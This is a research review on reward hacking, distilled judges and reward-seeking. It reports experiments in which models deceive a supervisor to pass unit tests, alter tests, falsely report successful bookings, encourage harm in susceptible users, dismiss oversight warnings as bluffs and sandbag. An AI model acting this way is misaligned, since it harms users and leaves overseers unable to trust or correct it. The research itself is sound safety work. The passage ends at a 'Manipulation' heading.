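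Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found the same pattern at Google DeepMind with much stronger models (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). They trained a policy roughly as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The policy's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined as the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They then had the policy also play a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed high for much longer. Without a word limit, though, the critic also exploited the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won on almost all the problems.

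Kenton and colleagues say a judge is easier to exploit when it is weaker than the policy. In Wang's experiments, a judge's ability to separate right from wrong was a better predictor of how badly training fooled it than the gap between judge and policy, though the data couldn't rule out an effect of the gap. Nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy, so the results provide little evidence about judges weaker than the policy.

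### Optimising too hard

Researchers call the general problem over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it with a "gold" reward model that played the part of true quality, while the policy was optimised against a less accurate judge. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows a curve of the form

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The values of α and β depend on the judge's size and training data. The gold score's slope is α − β − β log *d*, so the score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

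Training a policy without a separate judge doesn't avoid this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as direct preference optimisation.

More ratings improve performance only slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that developers allow. Beyond some point, allowing more divergence doesn't improve performance unless there are also more comparisons. The larger of the two preference collections discussed earlier has about eleven times as many comparisons as the smaller, but by this formula, using it instead would raise the best achievable performance by only about 10%.

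These laws leave out the errors that matter most for misleading people, which are the ones the judge shares with its raters. In such experiments, the gold model stands in for both the raters and the truth, so the experiments measure only how far the judge departs from the gold model. If the gold model imitates the raters, it will make the shared errors too, and the experiments will count those errors as quality.

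### Errors that fool only the judge

Many of the errors that policies learn to exploit in a judge would not fool a person. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. In *CriticHack* (2026), robot policies learned to perform the right action on the wrong object, because the reward model responded to the task but not to which object the instruction named. Anyone who knew the instruction and watched the robot would notice the mistake.

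Other cases are less clear. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points during training, while its answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. These changes might impress a hurried client but probably not a lawyer who looked up the citations.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how far judges' preferences diverge from people's, using pairs of answers that differed in one feature. Reward models diverged most on vagueness and jargon, by more than 50%, and least on structure, by about 15%. Adding jargon therefore mostly exploits the judge, while people also like neatly structured answers.

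Judges fitted to the same data can have very different weaknesses. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, fitted a Qwen-based judge and a Llama-based judge to comparisons from a single pool, and matched their accuracy. Neither judge checked facts. The researchers then trained policies against each judge and asked the policies about studies, towns and companies that don't exist.

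The Qwen-based judge gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained against it made up details in 97 to 100% of cases. They had done so in 83 to 95% of cases before training, so there was little room for an increase. The Llama-based judge gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, and policies trained against it made up details in only 17 to 30% of cases. But they left 67 to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead.

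Between 41% and 66% of the increase in the judges' scores was not matched by an increase in the gold score. But the policy did not agree with users' mistakes more often. The judges gave answers that agreed with mistakes about the same score as others, so agreeing brought no advantage. The researchers also examined what distinguished the answers that the judges overrated, and found no text addressed to the grader. This is what one would expect if training simply amplified whatever scored well.

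### When people make the same mistake

An error can mislead people on new questions only if the policy can repeat it outside its training examples and people miss it too.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied the first condition in 814 training runs. The policies either answered a factual question or said "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A preference about form carried over much better. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the policy also wrote longer answers to new questions.

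Errors on a whole kind of question also carried over from judge to policy. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, the policy said "I don't know" for 98% of the other former-state capitals it had been able to name. When Yue and Vance blocked that phrase, it gave the right capital 94% of the time. A user would have no particular reason to disbelieve the "I don't know", so training had created a false impression of what the policy could answer.

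Yue and Vance produced this effect without a judge in the training loop. They copied another set of verdicts and changed only the 12 about former states. The policy refused 5% of the new capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. The verdicts were enough to cause this, without the policy receiving any information about people.

If these results apply more widely, training mostly passes on habits of style and approach, such as sounding certain, offering what looks like evidence, or writing programs that pass simple tests. People short of time rely on the same signs.

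The second condition, that people miss the error, may depend on how capable the judge is. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes small judges trained on school mathematics solutions whose correctness a program had checked, and a larger model trained to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. When the judge's pretraining had used one ten-thousandth of the larger model's computing power, the wrong solutions turned into repetitive gibberish. When it had used one thousandth, and after several rounds in which new judges learned from earlier wrong solutions, the errors became small slips in otherwise sound solutions.

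People given a minute for each solution also got worse at catching these errors from round to round. No rater had labelled the judge's training data, so if this result is right, a judge can miss the same errors as people without having learned to do so from ratings. But the result comes from a pilot study of 10 people, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue might explain the decline, although practice should have made them better.

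Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found something similar for images in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They made small changes to pictures that caused computer vision models to misclassify them. Changes that worked across many models also influenced people who had only a short time to look. So when several quite different judges make the same mistake, people may well make it too.

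A panel of judges is therefore also a poor safeguard against errors the judges share. Yue and Vance trained policies against a majority vote of five judges, and the policies still refused 85 to 95% of the questions about former-state capitals that they could have answered correctly.

Making a judge imitate people more closely should remove the gibberish and endless apologies, which people would catch anyway. It removes far fewer of the errors that people miss, so these make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Developers who retrain a policy whenever they notice a fault in its outputs have the same problem, and this is the slower pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant described in 2019.

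Giving the judge information that raters lack is more promising. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), judges that could see the reference answer accepted none of the answers that human annotators considered wrong, in samples of 100 from before and after training. If a judge never accepts wrong answers, training can't reward the policy for giving them.

A grader with gaps doesn't always teach a policy to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programs written by a policy trained against incomplete unit tests. About 9% of the rewarded programs failed a stricter set of tests, and roughly half of those were definitely wrong. The study concludes that the policy collected this reward through selection and had not learned to exploit the gaps.

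## When does the policy itself learn to model its judge or the people behind it?

A policy can exploit its judge by habit alone. It models the judge when it predicts what the judge will reward and chooses its output to match. Its behaviour then changes when its beliefs about the judge change, where "belief" means only information that guides what the policy does.

Suppose the transit policy starts every plan with a one-page summary because such plans scored well in training. The team then gives it convincing evidence that the grader has stopped reading summaries. If the policy keeps writing them, the summary was a habit, but if it drops them and puts more work into the parts the grader still reads, it was acting on a prediction about the grader.

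Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. By their definition, a model seeks reward to the degree that it represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model can score highly without doing this. For example, a program in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race, and it needed no concept of a grader to do so.

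*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) explains why cheating is a poor sign of reward-seeking. A model can learn to skip difficult tests without reasoning about reward, and a model that does predict its grader will behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

### Graders, raters and users

A policy that models its grader may not be modelling a person, since the grader may be a set of unit tests. If the grader is a judge fitted to planners' ratings, a policy that predicts the judge also predicts the planners wherever the judge imitates them well. It could do this without any information about the planners as people. A policy that modelled the planners themselves would contain information missing from the judge's scores, such as how long planners spend on a report and what would make them look at it again.

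The user talking to the policy is usually not an annotator, and is often the person the policy has the most information about. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that a model generally has no information about the paid annotator who will rate a particular answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. A user who has typed three paragraphs about their life has given the model more personal information to use. Annotators also do this when they rate their own conversations with the model.

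### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Researchers have to change a policy's beliefs about its grader to find out whether it acts on them. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is an unreliable way to do this, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. When Højmark and colleagues used the prompt to set a grader's preferences against a user's, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the user's style.

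They therefore trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, describing a world where the desired belief is true. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI system acting on those preferences, so a model can't copy the behaviour.

Teaching one belief at a time gives ambiguous results. If a model learns that graders reward double quotes and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like double quotes too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain way of building lists. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style.

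Their solution was to put the grader in conflict with another party and to train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers feature *f* and the user prefers its opposite. The other learns the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies produce *f*:

grader gap = rate of *f* (grader wants *f*, user wants the opposite) − rate of *f* (grader wants the opposite, user wants *f*).

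Suppose *f* is double quotes. If the first copy uses them in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both the grader and users has a gap of about zero, and one that follows users has a negative gap.

For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues used log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate already close to 0 or 100% can't move much further. On that scale, rises from 50% to 73% and from 88% to 95% are each about one unit.

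They tested three Python style choices that nobody has strong moral views about: whether to build a list in a single expression or with a loop, which quotation marks to use, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop. The documents covered the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU regulation, which served as a control because it should matter little to a model. Each copy learned from about 9,200 documents, with the same amount of text for both parties.

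### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. This part of the run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 models, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They then gave every model 14 kinds of coding task.

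On average, the gap in the grader's favour over each other party grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authorities in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma.

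A preference for double quotes is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, a model needs a certain tool to finish its work, but to get access it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
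|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it learned from any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty. In a transcript the researchers picked as an illustration, the late model recalls that the leadership treats a broken promise as a serious failure. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests, which will fail if it stops, so it should make the promise and use the tool anyway.

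A second task, which puts the model under pressure to falsify safety reports, showed the same pattern. These results are much more worrying than the ones about style, because the late model's honesty depended mostly on its beliefs about the grader. But the grader it was thinking about in the transcript was a set of tests. It acted on information about how those tests would score its work, and deceived a supervisor in the process.

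### Checking the method on known cases

Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models with known training, because nobody knows in advance how much a grader's preferences influence a new model. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to satisfy users, one to satisfy the grader and one to satisfy OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version followed the preferences of the party it was trained to satisfy. In the choice between single expressions and loops, the version trained to satisfy the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points.

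The version trained to please users did less well, slightly favouring the grader over users on the other three kinds of task. The researchers attribute this to the training rather than the measurement, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the extra training did move it towards users. This is plausible, but the method still gave the expected ranking in most of the test cases, not all.

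A more independent check came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had trained two models to cheat. Both models received reward whenever their code passed unit tests, and both learned to alter the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each one with its original on the choice between single expressions and loops:

| Model | Average grader gap before | Average grader gap after learning to cheat |
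|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, and the cheating models also paid more attention to what a grader was supposed to think of their loops, so they had learned something more general than one trick. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, changed much less. This fits the impression Redwood had already formed that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply. Kimi may also have changed less because the documents were about the graders and leadership of another company, OpenAI.

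These two models learned from unit tests, without a learned judge or any raters, so human ratings aren't necessary to push a policy towards predicting its grader.

### Objections to the contrastive method

In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asked whether the method works only because models have not yet learned to distrust fake documents like these. An author replied that this may well be so, that such documents might stop working on models with a more coherent picture of the world, and that even current models could probably learn to spot them. Højmark and colleagues searched the tested models' outputs for signs of doubt about the planted beliefs and found no clear cases.

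The o3 result could also arise because later checkpoints learn more from the documents, or reason for longer and so recall more of them. But the gaps between users, leadership and EU law should then have grown too. This is the best argument for the o3 result, because most flaws in the documents would affect early and late checkpoints alike.

The extra training may change more than the intended belief, and this worry is harder to dismiss. The researchers measured retrained copies but drew conclusions about the original model. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by the same researchers, acknowledges that they never compared the two broadly on unrelated prompts. It also describes an attempt that went wrong, in which they tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would remove its knowledge if it scored too well on a test. The model sometimes concluded that the developers had already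 removed its knowledge and that it was no longer clever enough to do well, so it deliberately scored badly.

The models also often failed to recall the planted facts during a task, even when they could state them if asked. A small gap may therefore mean that a model isn't reward-seeking, or only that it didn't recall the facts. This makes the method better at detecting reward-seeking than at ruling it out. The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run.

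A commenter on LessWrong also noted that the study measured behaviour and did not look for a representation of the grader inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence of such a representation from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5. When researchers located and suppressed activity related to graders, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. By the structure test, this is better evidence that the model represents its grader than any behavioural gap would be. The same commenter quotes Anthropic's caution that the effects were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders encourage.

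### What written reasoning shows

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it seems to be an easier way to find out how they reason about their graders. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) examines this reasoning over the same part of o3's training. The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move by using knowledge from outside the story. In the paper, it means reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that the task itself does not mention.

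In one kind of metagaming, the model remarks that the task looks like an alignment test, meaning a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. On alignment tests, the share of answers with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during training, although the model had not trained on tasks of this kind. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. It also rose on a task where the reasoning stayed roughly the same length, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

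The extracts show a model considering several possible graders. In one, it considers whether a language model will rate how believable its answer is, and in another, whether there are hidden tests. It also came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was checking its work. It is hard to tell whether it meant a program or a person, and it may not have distinguished between them.

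A model's written reasoning can show that it has a concept and brings it up without prompting, but it is much weaker evidence of what causes the model's behaviour. On a task where models answer a survey about power-seeking, reasoning about oversight became more common during training, while the rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. Reasoning about a grader can accompany good behaviour, bad behaviour, or a wrong guess about what the grader rewards.

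A model's silence about graders is also ambiguous. After o3's capability training, alignment training reduced metagaming on the task about falsified reports from 54.9% to 2.7% of answers, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or to leave its thoughts about graders unwritten. On an impossible programming task, the same training reduced metagaming only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though it wrote nothing about one.

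Models rarely metagame in writing during ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal coding traffic and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures come from different models and can't be compared directly.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a small test that shows both the use and the limits of reading a model's reasoning. The user asks for one kind of number, but a note in the prompt suggests that a different kind earns reward. A late o3 checkpoint gave the kind favored by the note more often than an early one did. This difference appeared when the note used the word "reward", "score" or "grade" but not when it used "cost" or "loss", so the late checkpoint was responding to the meaning of the words.

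The late checkpoint sometimes followed the note even when the prompt warned that humans would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. When it did, its reasoning often dismissed the warning as a bluff, for example because nobody could review such a large dataset. This is a belief about the people behind the grader, including their limited time and their reasons for making threats. It is one of the few examples in this research where a policy seems to reason about overseers as people.

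Readers then disagreed about the model's motive. One argued that a model with a secret long-term goal would not reveal it on such an obvious test, so this one was probably pursuing reward for its own sake. A co-author of the post replied that the model might reasonably expect no serious consequences from getting caught, in which case the test can't distinguish the two motives. The model's reasoning was so long and convoluted that it could support almost any interpretation.

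### A model taught about reward models

The studies so far concern graders in general. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) is closer to learned judges because its experiment planted beliefs about reward models. The researchers taught a language model that reward models have certain biases and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited biases it had never been trained to exploit.

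A policy that had only learned habits could not have done this. No score had reinforced those behaviours, so they must have come from the model's information about what reward models score highly and a general tendency to produce it. In this experiment, the documents supplied the beliefs and the training on some of the biases taught the model to act on them, whereas ordinary training mixes the two.

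It doesn't show that policies normally acquire such beliefs, because the researchers wrote the biases down and put them into the model. In ordinary training, a policy would have to learn about its judge's biases from text or infer them from scores.

### Aiming at susceptible users

Williams and colleagues studied a policy that was rewarded based on feedback from the user in the conversation. Some companies are interested in training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free to collect. Experimenting on real users would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so another language model simulated the users and rated the replies.

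The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In one setting, a simulated user talked to a chatbot about a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users in the main experiment rated good advice highly. A minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it encouraged them.

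Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to identify them from cues in the conversation and encourage harmful behaviour in them, while behaving properly with the rest. The results held when the descriptions no longer called these users gullible, so the policy did not depend on that one label.

Even a small group of susceptible users can affect what a policy learns. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement to do harm, while the other 98% approve only of good advice. A policy that always gives good advice wins 98% approval, and one that always encourages harm wins 2%. Only a policy that can tell the users apart reaches 100%. The overall gain is just two points, but in conversations with susceptible users the reward rises from zero to full, and those are the conversations where training changes the policy's behaviour.

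Training on users' feedback therefore differs from training on a judge fitted to many people's ratings. An ordinary judge averages its raters' tastes, and most raters would reject a reply that encourages someone to take drugs. A judge could reproduce the effect only if it had learned to infer a rater's tastes from the prompt.

The reward here came from a language model instructed to respond as a particular type of person. This judge is closer to an explicit model of a human than most judges are, because the researchers could change its ratings by changing the description of the user. The policy didn't see that description, so it had to recognise the type of person from the conversation. It could probably do this because it had already learned from human writing how dependent people express themselves.

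It is less clear that the policy predicted users' reactions. It might have learned a conditional habit, such as "agree with people who sound like this", which requires recognising people but not predicting what they will do. When Williams and colleagues let the trained policy write out its reasoning, it was quite often willing to manipulate or deceive users in that reasoning, but it almost always argued that this was for their own good. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and warn that the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

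In another setting, the policy tried to book tickets with a tool that failed, and users could not see the failure. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second language model to filter harmful examples out of the training data, the false claims stopped, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead. Its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity often hardly changed, because those tests did not include the situations that triggered the behaviour.

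### Representations of the user

If policies respond to what kind of person they are talking to, their internal activity should contain information about that person. Researchers usually look for it with a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict something about the user from that activity. In 2024, Chen and colleagues fitted probes to Llama-2-Chat-13B and identified users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 91 to 98%.

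*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that these accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem. A formula that used only short sequences of words and letters from the conversation, with no language model, predicted the attributes almost as well. The users in the data were role-played, and their wording revealed their attributes. A probe could therefore succeed by picking up traces of that wording, even if the model doesn't represent the user. The model may still do so, but the probe's accuracy can't show whether it does.

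Changing the representation is a better test than reading it. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models multiple-choice questions about the users in real conversations. The questions covered 13 attributes, including education, trust in AI and whether the user was looking for the truth. They treated each model's answers, right or wrong, as its beliefs about the user.

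They then looked for a compact record of those beliefs. One copy of the model read the conversation, and a trained formula reduced its internal activity to 128 numbers. Another trained formula added those numbers to the internal activity of a second copy, which had to reproduce the first copy's answers. The second copy never saw the conversation, so any information about the user had to come through the 128 numbers.

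The researchers then edited the numbers, for instance to change a user the model took for a man into a woman, and checked whether the model's answers changed to match. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edits changed 78% of answers to the intended value, compared with 21% for edits of the same size to the raw activity and 13% for random edits. They also changed 37% of answers about other attributes, which they were not meant to affect. The method's advantage was smaller on the other two models.

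Edits also affected the models' ordinary writing, including their film recommendations. Most importantly for safety, Holmov and colleagues report that changing the model's belief about a user's intentions changed whether it refused the same harmful request.

This is much stronger evidence of a model of a person than anything researchers have found in an ordinary judge. The 128 numbers are a part of the system that represents the user, and changing them changes how the system treats that user. This nearly passes both the structure test and the use test. It falls short because the attributes describe who the user is and what they want, not how they would react to different answers.

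The experiment doesn't show where these beliefs came from. All three models had already learned to follow instructions, and the researchers did not compare them with versions that had only been pretrained. Feedback from a judge may have strengthened the beliefs, or only taught the models to use them.

### Incentive from the judge, knowledge from pretraining?

One natural reading of these results is that training against a judge gives a policy the incentive to predict people, while pretraining gives it the knowledge to do so. The table shows the source of each in the experiments above.

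| Experiment | What the policy responded to | What supplied the incentive | What supplied the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that cheat at coding, in Højmark and colleagues | An automatic grader | Unit tests | Invented documents |
| The o3 run, in Højmark and colleagues | An automatic grader | Reinforcement learning on capabilities | Invented documents |
| Marks and colleagues | Biases of reward models | Training to exploit some of them | Facts taught by the researchers |
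| Williams and colleagues | The user | A language model playing users | The conversation, and probably pretraining |
| Holmov and colleagues | The user | Unknown | The conversation, and earlier training |

Pretraining supplies much knowledge about people, as the experiment with blog posts showed. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues also found that current AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is weaker evidence about pretraining, because these systems have also been through many other kinds of training. But it shows that a policy can learn what persuades people before it is trained with a judge.

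Pretraining probably supplies the concept of a grader too. The LessWrong commenter who asked for internal evidence suggested that models get concepts such as tests, examiners and success criteria from human writing, and that reinforcement learning strengthens these concepts whenever they help earn reward. This would help explain how invented documents can redirect a model's behaviour, since the documents would only have to attach a new preference to a concept the model already has.

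The claim about incentives needs more qualification, because none of the experiments in the table that measured a reward's effect used an ordinary judge fitted to human ratings. Rewarding gpt-oss-120b for passing unit tests was enough to make it far more sensitive to its grader. So the incentive comes from optimising for a score, whether a distilled judge or something else produces it.

If a policy trains against a single judge whose scoring never changes, a fixed habit of writing what that judge scores highly will work just as well as predicting what it will reward each time. Prediction is more useful when the policy trains against many graders that reward different things, because the same method works for all of them. Højmark and colleagues give this as a reason to expect reward-seeking to grow as companies train on more tasks. If they are right, training against one reward model for chat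 answers should encourage reward-seeking less than training on a large and varied collection of coding tasks. Nobody seems to have tested this comparison.

The division also leaves out what a policy can learn from scores. In that experiment, the policy learned from 12 verdicts that one particular judge rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, which it could not have learned from any text on the internet. It may have learned this purely as a habit. We can't use the contrastive method to find out, because it measures how a policy responds to beliefs that researchers plant, not what the policy has concluded from its own scores.

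A judge fitted to planners' ratings could therefore teach the policy something that pretraining doesn't. Suppose these planners never read appendices, and plans that put their costs there score well. The policy could learn to put costs in appendices from the scores alone. It may already know from pretraining that busy readers skip them. If it connects the two, it can also hide costs from a reader who never rated anything, and find other places where that reader won't look.

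## Which of the dangers attributed to human models does a distilled judge bring?

*Thoughts on Human Models* lists six risks, which depend on different properties of a system. Whether a judge brings them also depends on how the transit team uses it. The team might use the judge only to discard finished plans that score badly, without training anything on its scores. It might train the policy on the judge's scores, so that the policy adapts to the judge. Or it might delete the judge after training and keep the policy.

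| Risk | What it needs | Judge that only filters | Judge and policy in training | Policy after the team deletes the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less independent audits | Mistakes shared with the auditors | Yes, but the plans are no worse | Yes, and training makes it worse | Yes |
| Wrongly encoded values | An accurate ranking of what people dislike, and something that optimises it | Slightly | Yes | Yes, until someone retrains it |
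| Manipulation | Predictions of how people react to different actions | No | Partly | Possibly |
| Threats | Goals that include what people value | No | Only if the policy acquires such goals | Only if the policy acquired such goals |
| Mind crime | A computation that matters morally | Very unlikely | Little changed by the judge | Little changed by the judge |
| Unexpected agents | A part that pursues its own goals | Unlikely | Possible in the policy, with any grader | Possible, with any grader |

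### Independent audits

Suppose half of the policy's plans are good, and the judge approves 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones. The planners who audit the results would approve plans at the same rates. Out of 1,000 plans, the judge approves 450 good ones and 100 bad ones, so 82% of the approved plans are good. If the auditors' mistakes are independent of the judge's, they approve 405 of those good plans and 20 of the bad ones, which raises the share of good plans to 95%. If the auditors make exactly the same mistakes as the judge, they approve all 550, and the share stays at 82%.

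Even when the mistakes are identical, the filter does no harm, because the auditors alone would have approved the same 550 plans. The danger is that the team counts one check as two and believes the figure is 95% when it is 82%. If the auditors' mistakes only partly matched the raters', the correct figure would fall between the two.

Training the policy against the judge makes shared blind spots between the judge and the auditors matter more. Suppose the policy learns to write bad plans that the judge approves 70% of the time, and half its plans are still bad. Then only 56% of the approved plans are good. Auditors with the same blind spots as the judge would not raise that share, but auditors who still caught 80% of the bad plans would raise it to 85%.

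An early experiment shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training a language model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human comparisons. The model learned to copy, and only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people. The raters strongly preferred the copied summaries, but the researchers thought the human-written ones captured the overall message better. They suspected that the raters were working fast and picked whichever summary copied.

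The same raters would easily have passed this policy in an audit. Their rule had some merit, since copied sentences are usually true. The researchers judged 29 of the policy's 30 news summaries accurate, against 6 of 30 before training. They could still see the problem because their standards differed from the raters'. When people chose the best of four Reddit summaries, two raters agreed 46% of the time, two researchers 61%, and a rater and a researcher only 38%. Random choice would give 25%. The margins of error are up to five points, so the gap between 46% and 38% is suggestive at best.

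Kumar and Garrabrant expected developers who reject bad versions of a system to put less pressure on it than optimisation inside it does. The difference in scale helps to explain why. If a team accepts or rejects 30 versions, its verdicts carry at most 30 bits of information about what the auditors miss. In OpenAI's summarisation experiment, by contrast, the policy went through about two million training episodes. A distilled judge applies the raters' standards automatically, at a scale that no team of auditors could match.

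With a distilled judge, that optimisation can happen in the training procedure, and the policy needn't contain a human model. This makes little difference for audits, because the final policy still tends to make the mistakes the raters miss, even after the team deletes the judge.

Shah accepted that a less independent audit is worse, other things being equal, but thought this mattered far less than training the system well. Shah also noted that a system can't do what people want without some information about what they want, so no useful system is completely independent of the people who check it. Another reader of the essay objected that transit is an unusually easy example, because travel times and reliability can be measured without asking anyone's opinion. A team checking a judge of poems or personal advice may have only other people's opinions to compare it with.

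### Wrongly encoded values

OpenAI also reported a bug that closely resembles the 2019 worry about a flipped sign. The task was to continue a passage from a book in a positive tone. Raters picked the happiest of four continuations and were instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy's reward combined the judge's score with a penalty for diverging too far from the language model it started as.

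A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The penalty is part of the reward, so it seems to have been reversed twice, leaving only the judge's score reversed. The policy kept writing natural language but quickly learned to produce only sexually explicit text, which OpenAI called "maximally bad output".

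The mathematics shows why the text stayed fluent. When the penalty works, ideal training makes the probability of a continuation *y* proportional to

ρ(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/β),

where ρ(*y*) is its probability under the original language model, *r*(*y*) is the judge's score and β is the strength of the penalty. The bug in effect replaced *r*(*y*) with −*r*(*y*). Suppose two continuations start out equally likely, with scores of 2 and −3, and β is 1. Correct training favours the happy one by 148 to 1, and the bug favours the offensive one by 148 to 1. Gibberish stays rare either way, because the original model gives it almost no probability.

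For this to happen, the judge only had to rank the outputs that people like least, not represent a rater, so the target test is the relevant one. It didn't need many labels either, since OpenAI found that about 5,000 comparisons were enough for good results on tasks like this. Each comparison is a choice among four options and carries at most two bits, so 5,000 of them carry at most 1.25 kilobytes.

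Reversing a judge of mathematical proofs would teach a policy to write invalid proofs. Reversing Holliday's transit formula would produce long journeys and districts with no service, a terrible network but not what its passengers fear most. The worst outputs under a judge of human approval are closer to what people fear most, as Kumar and Garrabrant predicted.

A reversed judge does much less damage as a filter than in training. As a filter, it can only pick the worst of the outputs that an ordinary policy produces. Training with it makes the policy produce such outputs regularly, even after the team deletes the judge.

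The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run that was going wrong, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line. This works only if raters see the policy's outputs during training, so it wouldn't help a team that collects its ratings once and then relies on the judge.

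Shah doubts that this kind of mistake would be catastrophic, because a catastrophe seems to require a powerful optimiser with a fixed objective that nobody can correct. OpenAI could correct its mistake, and the main harm was a bad training run. The bug is good evidence of which direction such a failure takes, but little evidence of how severe it would be in a more capable system.

### Manipulation

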